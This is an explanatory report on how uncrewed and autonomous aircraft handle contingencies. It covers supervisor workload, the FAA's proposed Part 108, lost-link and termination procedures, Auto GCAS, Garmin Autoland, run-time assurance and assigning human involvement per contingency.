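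Those defaults also have to work when many aircraft use them at once. If ten air taxis each divert to the nearest vertiport and it has four free pads, six of them arrive with nowhere to land, even though each choice would have been correct for a single aircraft. Boeing's concept addresses this by having operators and vertiport managers share reservations for landing slots and emergency sites, and by leaving room in the schedule for diversions.

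Supervisors can also save time by answering several requests with one decision. For example, the screen could show one question about whether all ten flights on the eastern route should go to their second alternate, instead of a separate question for each flight. In Boeing's design, the fleet manager can organise a response across the whole network, but the responsible supervisor must still approve each change to an aircraft in flight. If preparing a joint plan takes 10 minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds, a supervisor could handle all ten flights in 15 minutes instead of 60, but a mistake in the joint plan would affect all ten aircraft.

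### Experiments and waivers

Experiments do not support any single ratio, because their tasks differ so much. At the low end, in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005), 36 pilots flew one or two simulated military drones while navigating, searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Audible alerts and an autopilot both helped by reducing interference between these tasks. A pilot doing all of this is closer to being in the loop than over it, and even a second aircraft is a considerable burden.

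Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested a more automated task in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse. The researchers suggested that performance declines markedly once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

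This threshold should not be used by itself to set a ratio for aircraft. In the earlier example, a supervisor reaches 70% with 35 aircraft, and the mean wait is already 14 minutes at that point. The supervisor might still make good decisions, but many would come too late for an aircraft with a failing battery.

One person can supervise many more vehicles by commanding them in groups. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams and colleagues describe military field exercises in which one person directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground vehicles. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander could give one task to many vehicles, and losing a small drone at a training site is much less serious than losing an air taxi with passengers.

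The NASA studies described earlier add little evidence about how many aircraft one supervisor can handle, because HAT Lab mainly collected opinions and the delivery drone simulation had no human participants. A more useful experiment would vary both the number of aircraft and the share that need help at once, and record how many of those needing help received a correct answer in time.

US drone operators already run large fleets under waivers and exemptions that the FAA grants to individual operators. Zoldi writes in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that public safety agencies, utilities and large companies deploy hundreds of drones this way, with centralised oversight. Fleet size is weak evidence of how many aircraft each person supervises. A fleet of 300 drones needs 30 people on duty at a ratio of one to ten, but only six at one to fifty, and many of the drones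 may be on the ground at any moment. A good safety record over many ordinary flights is also weak evidence that a ratio is safe, unless it includes days when many aircraft needed help at once.

### What the proposed Part 108 asks of people

On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published a proposed rule that would replace much of this case-by-case approval with general rules for low-altitude drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The new rules, Part 108 of the US aviation regulations, would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, generally below 400 feet, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). They would not allow passengers, so an air taxi like Wisk's would need a different route to approval.

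The proposal makes the operator, usually a company, primarily responsible for safety, and divides the pilot's traditional role between two positions. An FAA fact sheet describes them for operators that hold a certificate, the approval needed for larger or riskier operations:

- Operations supervisor: responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and the training of staff.
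- Flight coordinator: directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary to keep conditions safe.

Neither would need a pilot's certificate from the FAA. The law firm Crowell & Moring says operators would designate flight coordinators "as needed", which suggests some operations might not have one.

Pilot Institute, a training company, quotes the FAA as calling the operations supervisor "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft". Existing US rules describe a pilot in command in similar words, but that pilot is responsible for a single aircraft. The supervisor of a fleet may not be watching any of its flights, and the coordinator who sees an emergency may have only minutes to act. An operator would therefore need to settle in advance which decisions a coordinator can make without asking the supervisor.

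The proposal does not appear to set a general number of aircraft per coordinator. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises section 108.210(b) as limiting coordinators to the number they can safely manage under both normal and emergency conditions, as assessed by FAA-approved standards. In the earlier example, 20 aircraft per coordinator might pass an assessment of ordinary workload but would fail one that included the storm, unless the default actions were safe for all the aircraft left waiting. The permitted number therefore depends heavily on whether the standards require operators to test such a case.

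Some industry experts read the draft differently. At a meeting Zoldi reports, they said it would allow one supervisor for a whole fleet in certain operations but only one drone per supervisor in others, even with equally capable automation. They called for limits based on demonstrated safety and technology. Zoldi cites no section of the draft for either limit, so this account is weaker evidence than Nilsson's summary of a specific provision. The approach the experts preferred is also close to what that provision seems to require.

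The draft does limit fleet size. According to DLA Piper, a permit, the simpler form of approval, would allow a package delivery company up to 100 active aircraft, an aerial surveying company 25 and an agricultural operator 10. Larger fleets would need a certificate. These limits apply to the operator as a whole. A delivery company with 100 active drones would need five coordinators on duty if each supervised 20 drones, or ten if each supervised 10.

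### What it asks of the aircraft

Under the proposal, coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the aircraft by hand. A coordinator could presumably tell a drone to land or return, but could not steer it through the landing. After a failure, the aircraft would therefore have to control itself for as long as any control remained possible.

Several industry groups objected that this would effectively rule out traditional piloting (DLA Piper, 2025). A DroneXL (2025) opinion piece proposes a separate category for low-risk flights by a certificated remote pilot, either flown manually or along simple programmed routes. The proposal is reasonable for one pilot mapping a field with one drone, but it would suit a delivery fleet poorly because a coordinator who hand-flies one of 20 drones cannot answer requests from the other 19. Manual control also adds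 little protection when a failure leaves the drone unstable or the link too slow.

The proposal leaves much of the technical detail to industry standards. Manufacturers would declare that their drones comply with standards the FAA has accepted, instead of going through traditional type certification. Nilsson says the design must address, among other subjects, structural strength, reliable hardware and software, and safe operating limits. The quality of a drone's default actions would depend heavily on those standards and on how thoroughly manufacturers test against them. Testing one failure on one drone would not reveal that a vertiport has too few pads for the drones sharing it. Operators would have to look for such conflicts across the fleet, because a manufacturer does not know how many drones will share a landing site.

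The final rule may differ from the proposal, which attracted more than a million comments. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, missing the 2 April deadline set by an executive order. Its contents were not yet public that month, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The rule has been under review since then, and the law requiring the rulemaking gives the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The agency had reopened the comment period in January, but only for questions about right of way and how aircraft broadcast their positions, not for the duties of supervisors and coordinators.

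## Full autonomy, where the aircraft handles the contingency alone

Under full autonomy, the aircraft handles the whole contingency without human help, just as it must carry out its default action alone when a supervisor cannot answer in time. Few aircraft handle every contingency alone, but many have a system that handles a particular one. Drones have lost-link procedures and flight termination, US fighters have automatic ground-collision avoidance, and some small crewed aircraft have Garmin's Autoland. A conscious pilot can override ground-collision avoidance and Autoland, so these two are fully autonomous only when the pilot cannot act.

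### No time, or nobody to ask

Some contingencies leave no time for a human to respond. A fighter diving towards a hillside may have two seconds left to begin pulling up, and its pilot may be unconscious.

In other contingencies, there is time but no human who can help. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus, and both pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot flew the planned route to Athens and then circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died. Passengers occasionally take over, but no safety case could count on that. AIN's *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A after Pilot's Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a 2024 flight on which the pilot died and a passenger landed the aircraft.

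For these contingencies, designers should compare the automation with an aircraft that nobody is flying. An automatic landing system that succeeds nine times in ten would be far less safe than a healthy pilot, but it would greatly improve the chances of passengers whose only pilot has collapsed. The case for accepting that failure rate is much weaker if the system also acts when a human could have coped.

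### Lost-link procedures

A typical lost-link procedure on a larger drone has four steps:

1. Trigger: no valid signal has arrived for a set time, such as 30 seconds. A shorter limit would start the procedure during brief, harmless dropouts.
2. Announcement: the transponder changes to code 7400, which tells controllers that the link is down.
3. Action: the aircraft flies a stored route, usually to a holding point where the link is likely to return.
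4. End state: if the link returns, the remote pilot takes over. Otherwise the aircraft lands at a stored site or flies to a place where it can safely end the flight.

A small drone may simply climb to a set height, fly straight home and land.

The remote pilot makes the important choices before the link fails, so the stored route has to stay up to date. A straight return at 60 metres is safe over open fields, but not if the drone has since flown behind a 90-metre mast. A careful operator updates the route during the flight, or has the automation check it against a map of obstacles.

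The procedure may also fail to start. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington, D.C. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the helicopter from turning back. Its operators regained control after about half an hour.

### Flight termination

Flight termination deliberately ends a flight to protect people elsewhere. The trigger may be a command from the ground, a breach of a geographical boundary, or a failure that leaves the aircraft uncontrollable. The system usually has only one response available, which is to stop the motors, open a parachute, or set the control surfaces so that the aircraft spirals down.

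The designer has to keep people out of the area where the drone could land, and a parachute can make this area larger. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 120 metres. If its motors stop, it falls for about 5 seconds and lands about 75 metres ahead, ignoring air resistance. Under a parachute that descends at 5 metres per second, it takes 24 seconds to come down, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it about 190 metres. The parachute makes the impact much gentler, but the drone has to stay farther from crowds.

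In September 2009, pilots lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and it headed for the border. The US Air Force had to improvise, using a crewed fighter to shoot it down. Few civilian operators could do that, so their drones need a termination system that works when the normal controls have failed. Installing one is not enough, because it can also fail, as the kill switch did at Goodwood.

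### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents a fighter from flying into the ground while its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. On the F-16, it works as follows:

1. It locates the aircraft on a stored map of terrain heights and works out the profile of the ground ahead.
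2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
3. It starts this manoeuvre when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. Before that, two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as the time runs out.
4. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The height needed for a pull-up is roughly:

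height lost = speed² × (1 − cos of the dive angle) / (4 × gravity)

The factor of 4 is the 5 g pull minus the 1 g that holds the aircraft up. At 250 metres per second, recovering from a 30-degree dive takes about 210 metres of height, and recovering from a 60-degree dive takes about 800 metres. In the steeper dive, the aircraft loses almost 220 metres more for each second of delay, so the recovery would have to start much higher if the aircraft waited for a pilot to respond.

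The developers ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would interrupt the mission and might expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Waiting until the last moment reduces these nuisance activations but leaves little margin for errors in the map or the measured position.

Auto GCAS has saved more than ten pilots, according to the US military and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. Auto GCAS began to pull up below 9,000 feet, and the student regained consciousness during the maneuver. Such cases are fairly strong evidence that the system saves lives, because it acts so late that the aircraft would very probably have crashed without it.

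The record of nuisance activations is less clear. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early service. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, and tended to attribute its faults to hardware. The interviews do not give a rate of unnecessary activations per flight hour, which is needed to weigh the system's benefits against its drawbacks. They also showed that the chevrons could change how pilots fly, if a pilot routinely uses them to judge how low it is safe to go rather than as a last defence.

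### Garmin Autoland

Autoland lands an aircraft whose pilot cannot. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes most of the sequence:

1. Trigger: a pilot or passenger presses a button, or the system activates automatically. Automatic triggers include loss of cabin pressure, a long period in a mode that levels the wings, and prolonged inactivity by the pilot. The aircraft's manufacturer decides which of these to use.
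2. Delay: the pilot has up to 10 seconds to cancel after someone presses the button, and about 2 minutes after an automatic activation.
3. Announcement: the transponder changes to the emergency code 7700, and a synthetic voice announces the plan on the frequency in use and on the emergency frequency.
4. Choice: the system compares airports within 200 nautical miles by weather, terrain, fuel and runway.
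5. Action: the aircraft flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or obstacles are close, and then turns and descends towards the airport. It can also follow TCAS advisories on the way.
6. End state: it lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down its engines.

A pilot who recovers can disconnect the system at any time.

Relying on the two-minute delay alone would be dangerous after a loss of cabin pressure at high altitude, because the pilot could lose consciousness well before it ended. A separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, therefore brings the aircraft to a lower altitude first. Autoland then activates if the pilot still does not interact with the controls.

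Autoland became available on more aircraft in 2026, including the Phenom 300EV business jet. *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro* (Daleo, 2026) reports that both the FAA and EASA have approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. The FAA has also approved it for the Epic E1000 AX, where passengers can activate it from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

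### The King Air in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. In AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The company says Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft then flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely.

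Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator says they chose to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the flight and were ready to take over. According to The Air Current, Autoland can activate after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, and apparently did so here. If so, the pilots probably had a chance to stop it before it took control, as well as throughout the approach.

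Most of this account comes from the operator, which had an interest in defending its crew, but some of it has independent support. A recording of the tower frequency contains Autoland's announcements, and another pilot heard a man who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask report the loss of pressure. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* covers the official response, but at that stage the NTSB was only gathering information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. An investigator's report could establish when each system engaged and what the pilots did in the meantime.

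According to Garmin, the activation reported in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* was the first complete use of Autoland in an actual emergency. It shows that the system can choose an airport, announce its plan and land in difficult conditions outside a planned test. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, since even a system that failed half the time could easily have succeeded once. By then, more than 1,700 aircraft carried Autoland, and it had taken about five years for one of them to need it from start to finish. Most of the evidence for its reliability will therefore have to come from tests and analysis for a long time.

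The event also does not show that the flight would have been safe without pilots, because they were in practice on the loop and could have taken over if a vehicle had entered the runway or the system had flown towards a mountain. It is unclear whether Autoland prevented an accident, since two conscious pilots with oxygen might well have landed safely themselves.

The operator describes the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)", which suggests that the pilots could not keep the automatic flying while choosing the runway or correcting the radio messages. Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" although both pilots were awake. A simple system with no options is probably best for a passenger whose pilot has died, but a conscious crew would benefit from being able to take back part of the task.

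### Run-time assurance

Engineers can examine a fixed recovery manoeuvre thoroughly, but a complex or learned controller may behave in ways that they cannot fully predict. Run-time assurance allows such a controller to fly within limits that simpler equipment enforces. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to build this kind of system, which has four main parts:

- Complex controller: flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
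- Monitor: compares the aircraft's state with a safety limit many times a second.
- Switch: transfers control when the aircraft is about to cross the limit.
- Backup: flies a simple response that engineers have thoroughly verified, such as a climb or a landing.

*Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs et al., 2023) uses Auto GCAS as an example, in which the pilot takes the place of the complex controller.

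The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. For a drone that must not hit the ground, the switching condition could be:

measured height − allowance for sensor error ≤ speed × (checking interval + backup delay) + speed² / (2 × acceleration)

Speed here means the rate of descent, and acceleration means how quickly the backup can reduce it. Suppose the drone descends at 20 metres per second, the interval and delay total 0.5 seconds, and the backup can accelerate the drone upwards at 5 metres per second squared. The drone descends 10 metres before the backup takes effect and another 40 metres before it stops. With 10 metres added for sensor error, the monitor switches to the backup at a measured height of 60 metres.

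The calculation protects the drone only if its assumptions hold:

| Condition | True height at the switch | Height needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 60 metres | 50 metres | The drone stops 10 metres above the ground |
| The altimeter reads 15 metres too high | 45 metres | 50 metres | The drone hits the ground |
| A damaged motor halves the acceleration | 60 metres | 90 metres | The drone hits the ground |
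| The drone descends at 30 metres per second, but the sensor shows 20 | 60 metres | 105 metres | The drone hits the ground |

The monitor and the switch work correctly in all four cases. In the second and fourth they receive wrong data, and in the third the backup is weaker than its designers assumed. A larger margin would help, but it would also make the monitor interrupt safe manoeuvres more often.

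The backup also has to be safe at every point where the switch could occur. If a parachute needs 30 metres to open, it cannot protect a drone that fails at 20 metres. The designer then has to provide another backup for low altitude, or keep the complex controller from flying there. A backup may also work for only a limited time. A fixed-wing drone, for example, can circle safely after a navigation fault until its battery is empty.

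When these conditions hold, the safety case can rely mainly on the simple parts. If a learned controller reaches a limit once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor, switch and backup together fail once in 10,000 such events, the aircraft crosses the limit once in 10 million hours. The safety case would still need evidence for how often the controller reaches the limit, but engineers would not have to explain everything the controller might do.

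However, the monitor enforces only the limits it checks. A learned contingency manager could stay within every limit on height, speed and battery charge and still take a sick passenger to an airport with no hospital nearby. Run-time assurance is therefore much better suited to keeping an aircraft away from the ground than to judging whether it has chosen the best destination.

### What EASA would ask of a learned function

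Standards for conventional aviation software call for engineers to trace a program's behavior to written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) explains that this is insufficient for AI-based systems because their development depends on data. Engineers cannot point to a line of code that explains why a neural network chose one landing site over another.

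EASA's rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, does not cover Level 3, the highest level on the agency's AI scale. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment until 12 August. This draft explores Level 3 for the first time, but it is non-binding guidance, so no European rule yet sets requirements for learned functions at this level.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it expects for AI in general. Developers should define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works safely and reliably within them. They should also show that their data are representative, test the system's robustness, and monitor its performance in service. A learned landing-site selector trained only on summer images might mistake a frozen lake for a field, so its developers could collect images from every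 season and type of terrain in which it will fly, then test it on places it has not seen.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains what Level 3 would add. At Level 3A, a human oversees the system remotely and intervenes when it raises an alert. At Level 3B, no human is involved. For operations that no human watches, the draft proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system emulates a human overseer. It also includes measures to reduce the remaining risks of operating with little or no human oversight.

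Delegated oversight resembles run-time assurance and would have a similar weakness if the overseer shared sensors with the system it oversees. It would also be harder to build if the overseer had to judge decisions as a human would, instead of checking a few limits.

Another proposal would allow EASA to lower the required assurance level by one when an AI system makes the operation safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This would suit a system like Autoland if it used a learned function, because the aircraft might otherwise have no one flying it. But the benefit depends on how often the system activates when it should not, and developers can only estimate that rate until the system enters service.

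According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. This position is strong when the crew has time to decide, as in a diversion with half an hour to spare. It offers little help when the pilots are unconscious, because a ban on automatic decisions would not protect anyone's authority in that case.

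### How autonomous responses fail

An autonomous response can be wrong when the contingency differs from the one its designers planned for. The lost-link procedure at Nogales, for example, was designed for a failure of the link alone, and called for a climb that was impossible because the engine had stopped. Designers can test combinations of failures, but twenty possible failures make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An aircraft that checks what it can still do before choosing a response, as in the architecture that Gregory and colleagues propose, does not need a separate rule for each combination, but it still needs sensors that can detect the problem.

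A false trigger can turn a safe flight into an emergency. In March 1999, the US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, over California because its termination system, working as intended, responded to a termination signal from a test at another range. Autoland has also activated unexpectedly. IFATCA describes a Cirrus SF50 jet that hit an unidentified object while approaching Austin, Texas, in September 2024. The pilot landed the aircraft, and early data showed that Autoland had activated twice, for 10 seconds each time.

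A pilot's ability to cancel makes a large difference to whether such a system is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that the only pilot of an aircraft becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and that the automatic landing then succeeds nine times in ten. The system prevents 0.9 accidents per million hours. Suppose it also activates falsely ten times in those million hours:

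- If a pilot can cancel, and a false activation causes an accident only once in 1,000 cases, false activations cause 0.01 accidents.
- If nobody can cancel, and one automatic landing in ten fails, they cause one accident, which is slightly more than the system prevents.

A good record on crewed aircraft therefore does not transfer directly to an aircraft that nobody can take over.

Bad sensor data can cause errors in both a controller and the protection meant to catch those errors. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a test flight, killing all seven people aboard. The BEA found that water had frozen inside two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow, so both stayed at almost the same value. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its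 stall protection, which did not intervene. Comparing three sensors protects against the failure of one, but a single cause can affect two. A monitor that used a different type of measurement, such as one based on airspeed and weight, would be less vulnerable.

Two protections can also give conflicting commands. In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seconds later their TCAS issued a climb advisory. The crew kept descending, the Boeing also descended as its own TCAS advised, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. One of these protections was a human, but two automated systems can conflict in the same way. If a drone's collision avoidance commands a right turn and the system that keeps it inside its boundary commands a left turn, averaging the two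 commands would send it straight ahead into the other aircraft.

International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Designers of autonomous aircraft have to set similar priorities before the flight. Avoiding a collision should usually take priority over staying inside a boundary, but not if a crowd is standing just beyond the boundary. A fixed ranking is easy to test, while one that depends on the situation needs more information and creates more cases to check.

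### Surprise for air traffic control

A controller normally learns about an emergency from the pilot and can ask what the aircraft will do next. An autonomous aircraft may change course before the controller knows that anything is wrong. IFATCA supports automatic emergency systems because they can save lives, but warns that ICAO has no standards for how they should behave. Manufacturers have made different choices:

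| System | When it acts | Path | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dassault Automatic Descent Mode | The autopilot is on, the aircraft is above 30,000 feet, and cabin pressure has fallen to the equivalent of 9,700 feet or higher | Turns 90 degrees left and descends | 15,000 feet |
| Airbus Automatic Emergency Descent | The crew does not respond within 15 seconds of an alert about cabin pressure | Descends straight ahead on a selected heading, or about 3 nautical miles to the right of the planned route | About 10,000 feet, or higher over mountains |
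| Garmin Autoland | Someone presses the button, or an automatic trigger activates it | Usually straight and level for 25 seconds, then towards the chosen airport | On the runway |

Two aircraft with the same problem on the same route could thus turn in opposite directions. Procedures for human pilots also vary by region. In Europe, pilots should turn away from their route before an emergency descent, while over the North Atlantic they should descend midway between two organised tracks. An automatic system that behaves the same way everywhere would violate the local procedure in some places.

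Autoland flies level for 25 seconds before it turns, which gives controllers little time to move other traffic. At 240 knots, the aircraft covers less than two nautical miles in that time. Controllers may also miss the announcements, because many of them, according to IFATCA, are not required or even able to listen to the emergency frequency.

In Colorado, the announcements gave the tower useful information, including the runway and expected landing time. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and told another pilot that the airport was closed. The tower had no way to ask Autoland a question, and the message about pilot incapacitation was wrong. A message the crew could select, such as "pilots conscious and monitoring", would have given emergency services a better idea of what to expect.

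A European research project, SOLO, is studying what controllers should do when an airliner lands without a functioning crew. One question is when to close the runway to other traffic. DFS, Germany's air traffic control provider, tested closing it when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, while CRIDA, a Spanish research centre, suggested 50. At an average of 180 knots, the aircraft would cover these distances in about 8 and 17 minutes. If an aircraft normally lands every two minutes, the longer closure would delay or divert about eight aircraft instead of four. The shorter closure leaves less time to clear the runway, and IFATCA notes that current automation is not guaranteed to detect an obstacle there and go around.

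Controllers in the simulations understood the situation well, partly because they heard the automated messages on the emergency frequency. But IFATCA considers the simulations unrealistically "perfect" and expects real workloads to be higher. The participants were also prepared for an incapacitated crew, just as the simulator pilots who repeated Flight 1549's emergency were prepared for that event. A better test would introduce the incapacitation without warning on a busy shift and include controllers who cannot hear the emergency frequency.

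The project has not settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft at a safe distance when the automation chooses its own path. IFATCA argues that controllers should not be held accountable for a conflict caused by a system whose behaviour they were never taught. Its draft policy, presented in April 2026, would require automatic emergency systems to follow ICAO's procedures for conventionally piloted aircraft, and calls for controllers to be trained on these systems. Common procedures would help most in the first minute, when a controller has to move nearby traffic and cannot ask the aircraft where it is going.

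## Giving each contingency its own level

The right level of human involvement differs between contingencies, so designers have to choose it for each one separately. Four questions settle most cases:

- Time: how soon must a response start, and could a person notice the problem, decide and act before then?
- Information: who knows more about what matters to the choice, the automation or a person?
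- Values and permissions: does the choice weigh one person's interests against another's, or need a permission, so that someone must answer for it?
- Default action: is there something the aircraft can safely do if nobody responds?

The first question is whether a person can respond in time. If not, the automation has to respond, whatever the answers to the other questions, and people have to settle any questions of values and permissions before the flight. If there is also no safe default action, no level of human involvement will solve the problem, and the designer has to change the aircraft or the route. For example, an air taxi should not fly a route on which a rotor failure would leave it without a reachable landing site.

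### Five contingencies on one air taxi

Suppose an uncrewed air taxi with wings and eight rotors is carrying four passengers across a city. A remote supervisor is responsible for it and two other air taxis. The figures and assignments below are invented for illustration.

Another aircraft is 25 seconds from colliding with the air taxi. The remote pilot in the earlier time budget needed at least 27 seconds, so the automation has to avoid the collision alone. The manoeuvre may take the air taxi off its cleared route, so the operator needs advance approval for such deviations.

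A failed rotor requires two decisions. The flight controls must redistribute thrust among the other seven rotors within a fraction of a second, which no person can do. There is a minute or two to choose a landing site. The automation can identify which sites are within reach, but the supervisor may know that one of them has a fire crew. The air taxi therefore turns towards the nearest suitable site at once. The supervisor passes the other two aircraft to a colleague, watches the flight, and can choose a different site.

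After a lost link, the air taxi continues along its cleared route and lands on its reserved pad, because controllers and vertiport staff already expect it there.

The destination closes when the air taxi is 9 minutes away. The aircraft can fly on or circle for 12 minutes before it has to leave for its alternate, without using its emergency reserve. This gives the supervisor time to help, and the supervisor may know that the vertiport will reopen in five minutes. But the supervisor may be busy, especially if the closure affects all three air taxis. The air taxi therefore asks the supervisor, but leaves for the alternate if it gets no answer within 10 minutes.

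When a passenger falls ill, a companion can describe the symptoms over the intercom, and a doctor can advise the supervisor. The supervisor may have to choose between the nearest vertiport and one beside a hospital five minutes farther away. This choice can also affect the other passengers, so a person should make it and be accountable for it. If the supervisor does not respond, the flight continues as planned. That is tolerable with 9 minutes left to fly, but might be fatal on a two-hour flight.

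| Contingency | Level | Default action | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on a collision course | Full autonomy | Avoid it, then rejoin the route | A person cannot respond within 25 seconds |
| Failed rotor: staying stable | Full autonomy | Redistribute the thrust | The controls must respond in a fraction of a second |
| Failed rotor: choosing a site | Human on the loop | Land at the nearest suitable site | The turn is urgent, but the supervisor may know of a better site |
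| Lost link | Full autonomy | Continue to the reserved pad | No command can reach the aircraft |
| Closed destination | Human over the loop | Leave for the alternate after 10 minutes | There is time to ask, but the supervisor may be busy |
| Passenger taken ill | Human in the loop | Continue as planned | The decision needs medical information and someone to answer for it |

None of these assignments uses human fallback, because the air taxi always has an acceptable action that does not require a person to take over at short notice.

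A level also has to specify who is responsible for the outcome, since that may not be the person or system that acts. Barrett and IJtsma (2021), in *Modeling Contingency Management in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management*, assigned both roles separately for each function. In their scenario, a radar fails near Columbus, Ohio, as an airliner, a police drone and a drone carrying a liver for transplant approach each other. They simulated two ways of dividing seven functions. In one, people restricted the airspace, monitored the system, issued notices and rerouted the drones. In the other, automation did all four, but a human supervisor remained responsible.

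More automation gave the supervisor more monitoring to do and required people and machines to exchange more information. The extra monitoring is partly built into the model, as it was in the simulation of delivery drones, so the result is better evidence of where this work would arise than of how much of it real supervisors would do. On the air taxi, it would arise whenever the automation starts a diversion that the supervisor is responsible for.

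### When the destination closes during a lost link

Each assignment works when its contingency occurs alone, but contingencies can coincide. Suppose the link is already down when the destination closes. The assignment for the closed destination fails, because it relies on a supervisor whose answer can no longer reach the aircraft. What happens next depends on how the air taxi learns about the closure.

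If the vertiport broadcasts the closure directly to aircraft, the air taxi waits 10 minutes for an answer that cannot arrive, then leaves for the alternate with only 2 minutes of margin left.

If the news normally comes over the supervisor's link, the air taxi never receives it, and the 10-minute timer never starts. The aircraft follows its lost-link procedure and reaches the closed vertiport after 9 minutes, with 3 minutes of cruising energy to spare. Suppose it then hovers for one minute while its cameras examine the blocked pad, and that hovering uses energy four times as fast as cruising. The hover uses four minutes of cruising energy, one more than the aircraft had to spare, so it has to use its emergency reserve to reach the alternate.

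The designer can fix this by giving the aircraft full autonomy to handle a closed destination while the link is down. The air taxi would leave for the alternate as soon as it learned of the closure, and the vertiport would need a separate channel to announce the closure. The supervisor could still help from the ground by asking the alternate to keep a pad free, but only if the aircraft's behaviour is predictable.

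The five contingencies form ten pairs, few enough for the designer to check individually. For each pair, the designer can check whether one contingency removes something that the response to the other needs. Losing the link does not affect collision avoidance. If a rotor has also failed, losing the link prevents the supervisor from choosing another site, but the default action still works. If a passenger is also ill, the supervisor can no longer divert the aircraft, so the designer would have to decide whether continuing as planned is still acceptable or whether passengers need a button that commands an early landing.

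### Gaps, overlaps and unclear transfers

Larger systems need a more systematic check. In the *STPA Handbook*, Nancy Leveson of MIT introduces System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards that covers unsafe interactions as well as component failures. An accident can happen even though every component works as its designers intended. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent, such as an air taxi running out of energy in flight.
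2. Map who can command what, and what feedback they receive. For the air taxi, this includes the automation, the supervisor, the vertiport and air traffic control.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

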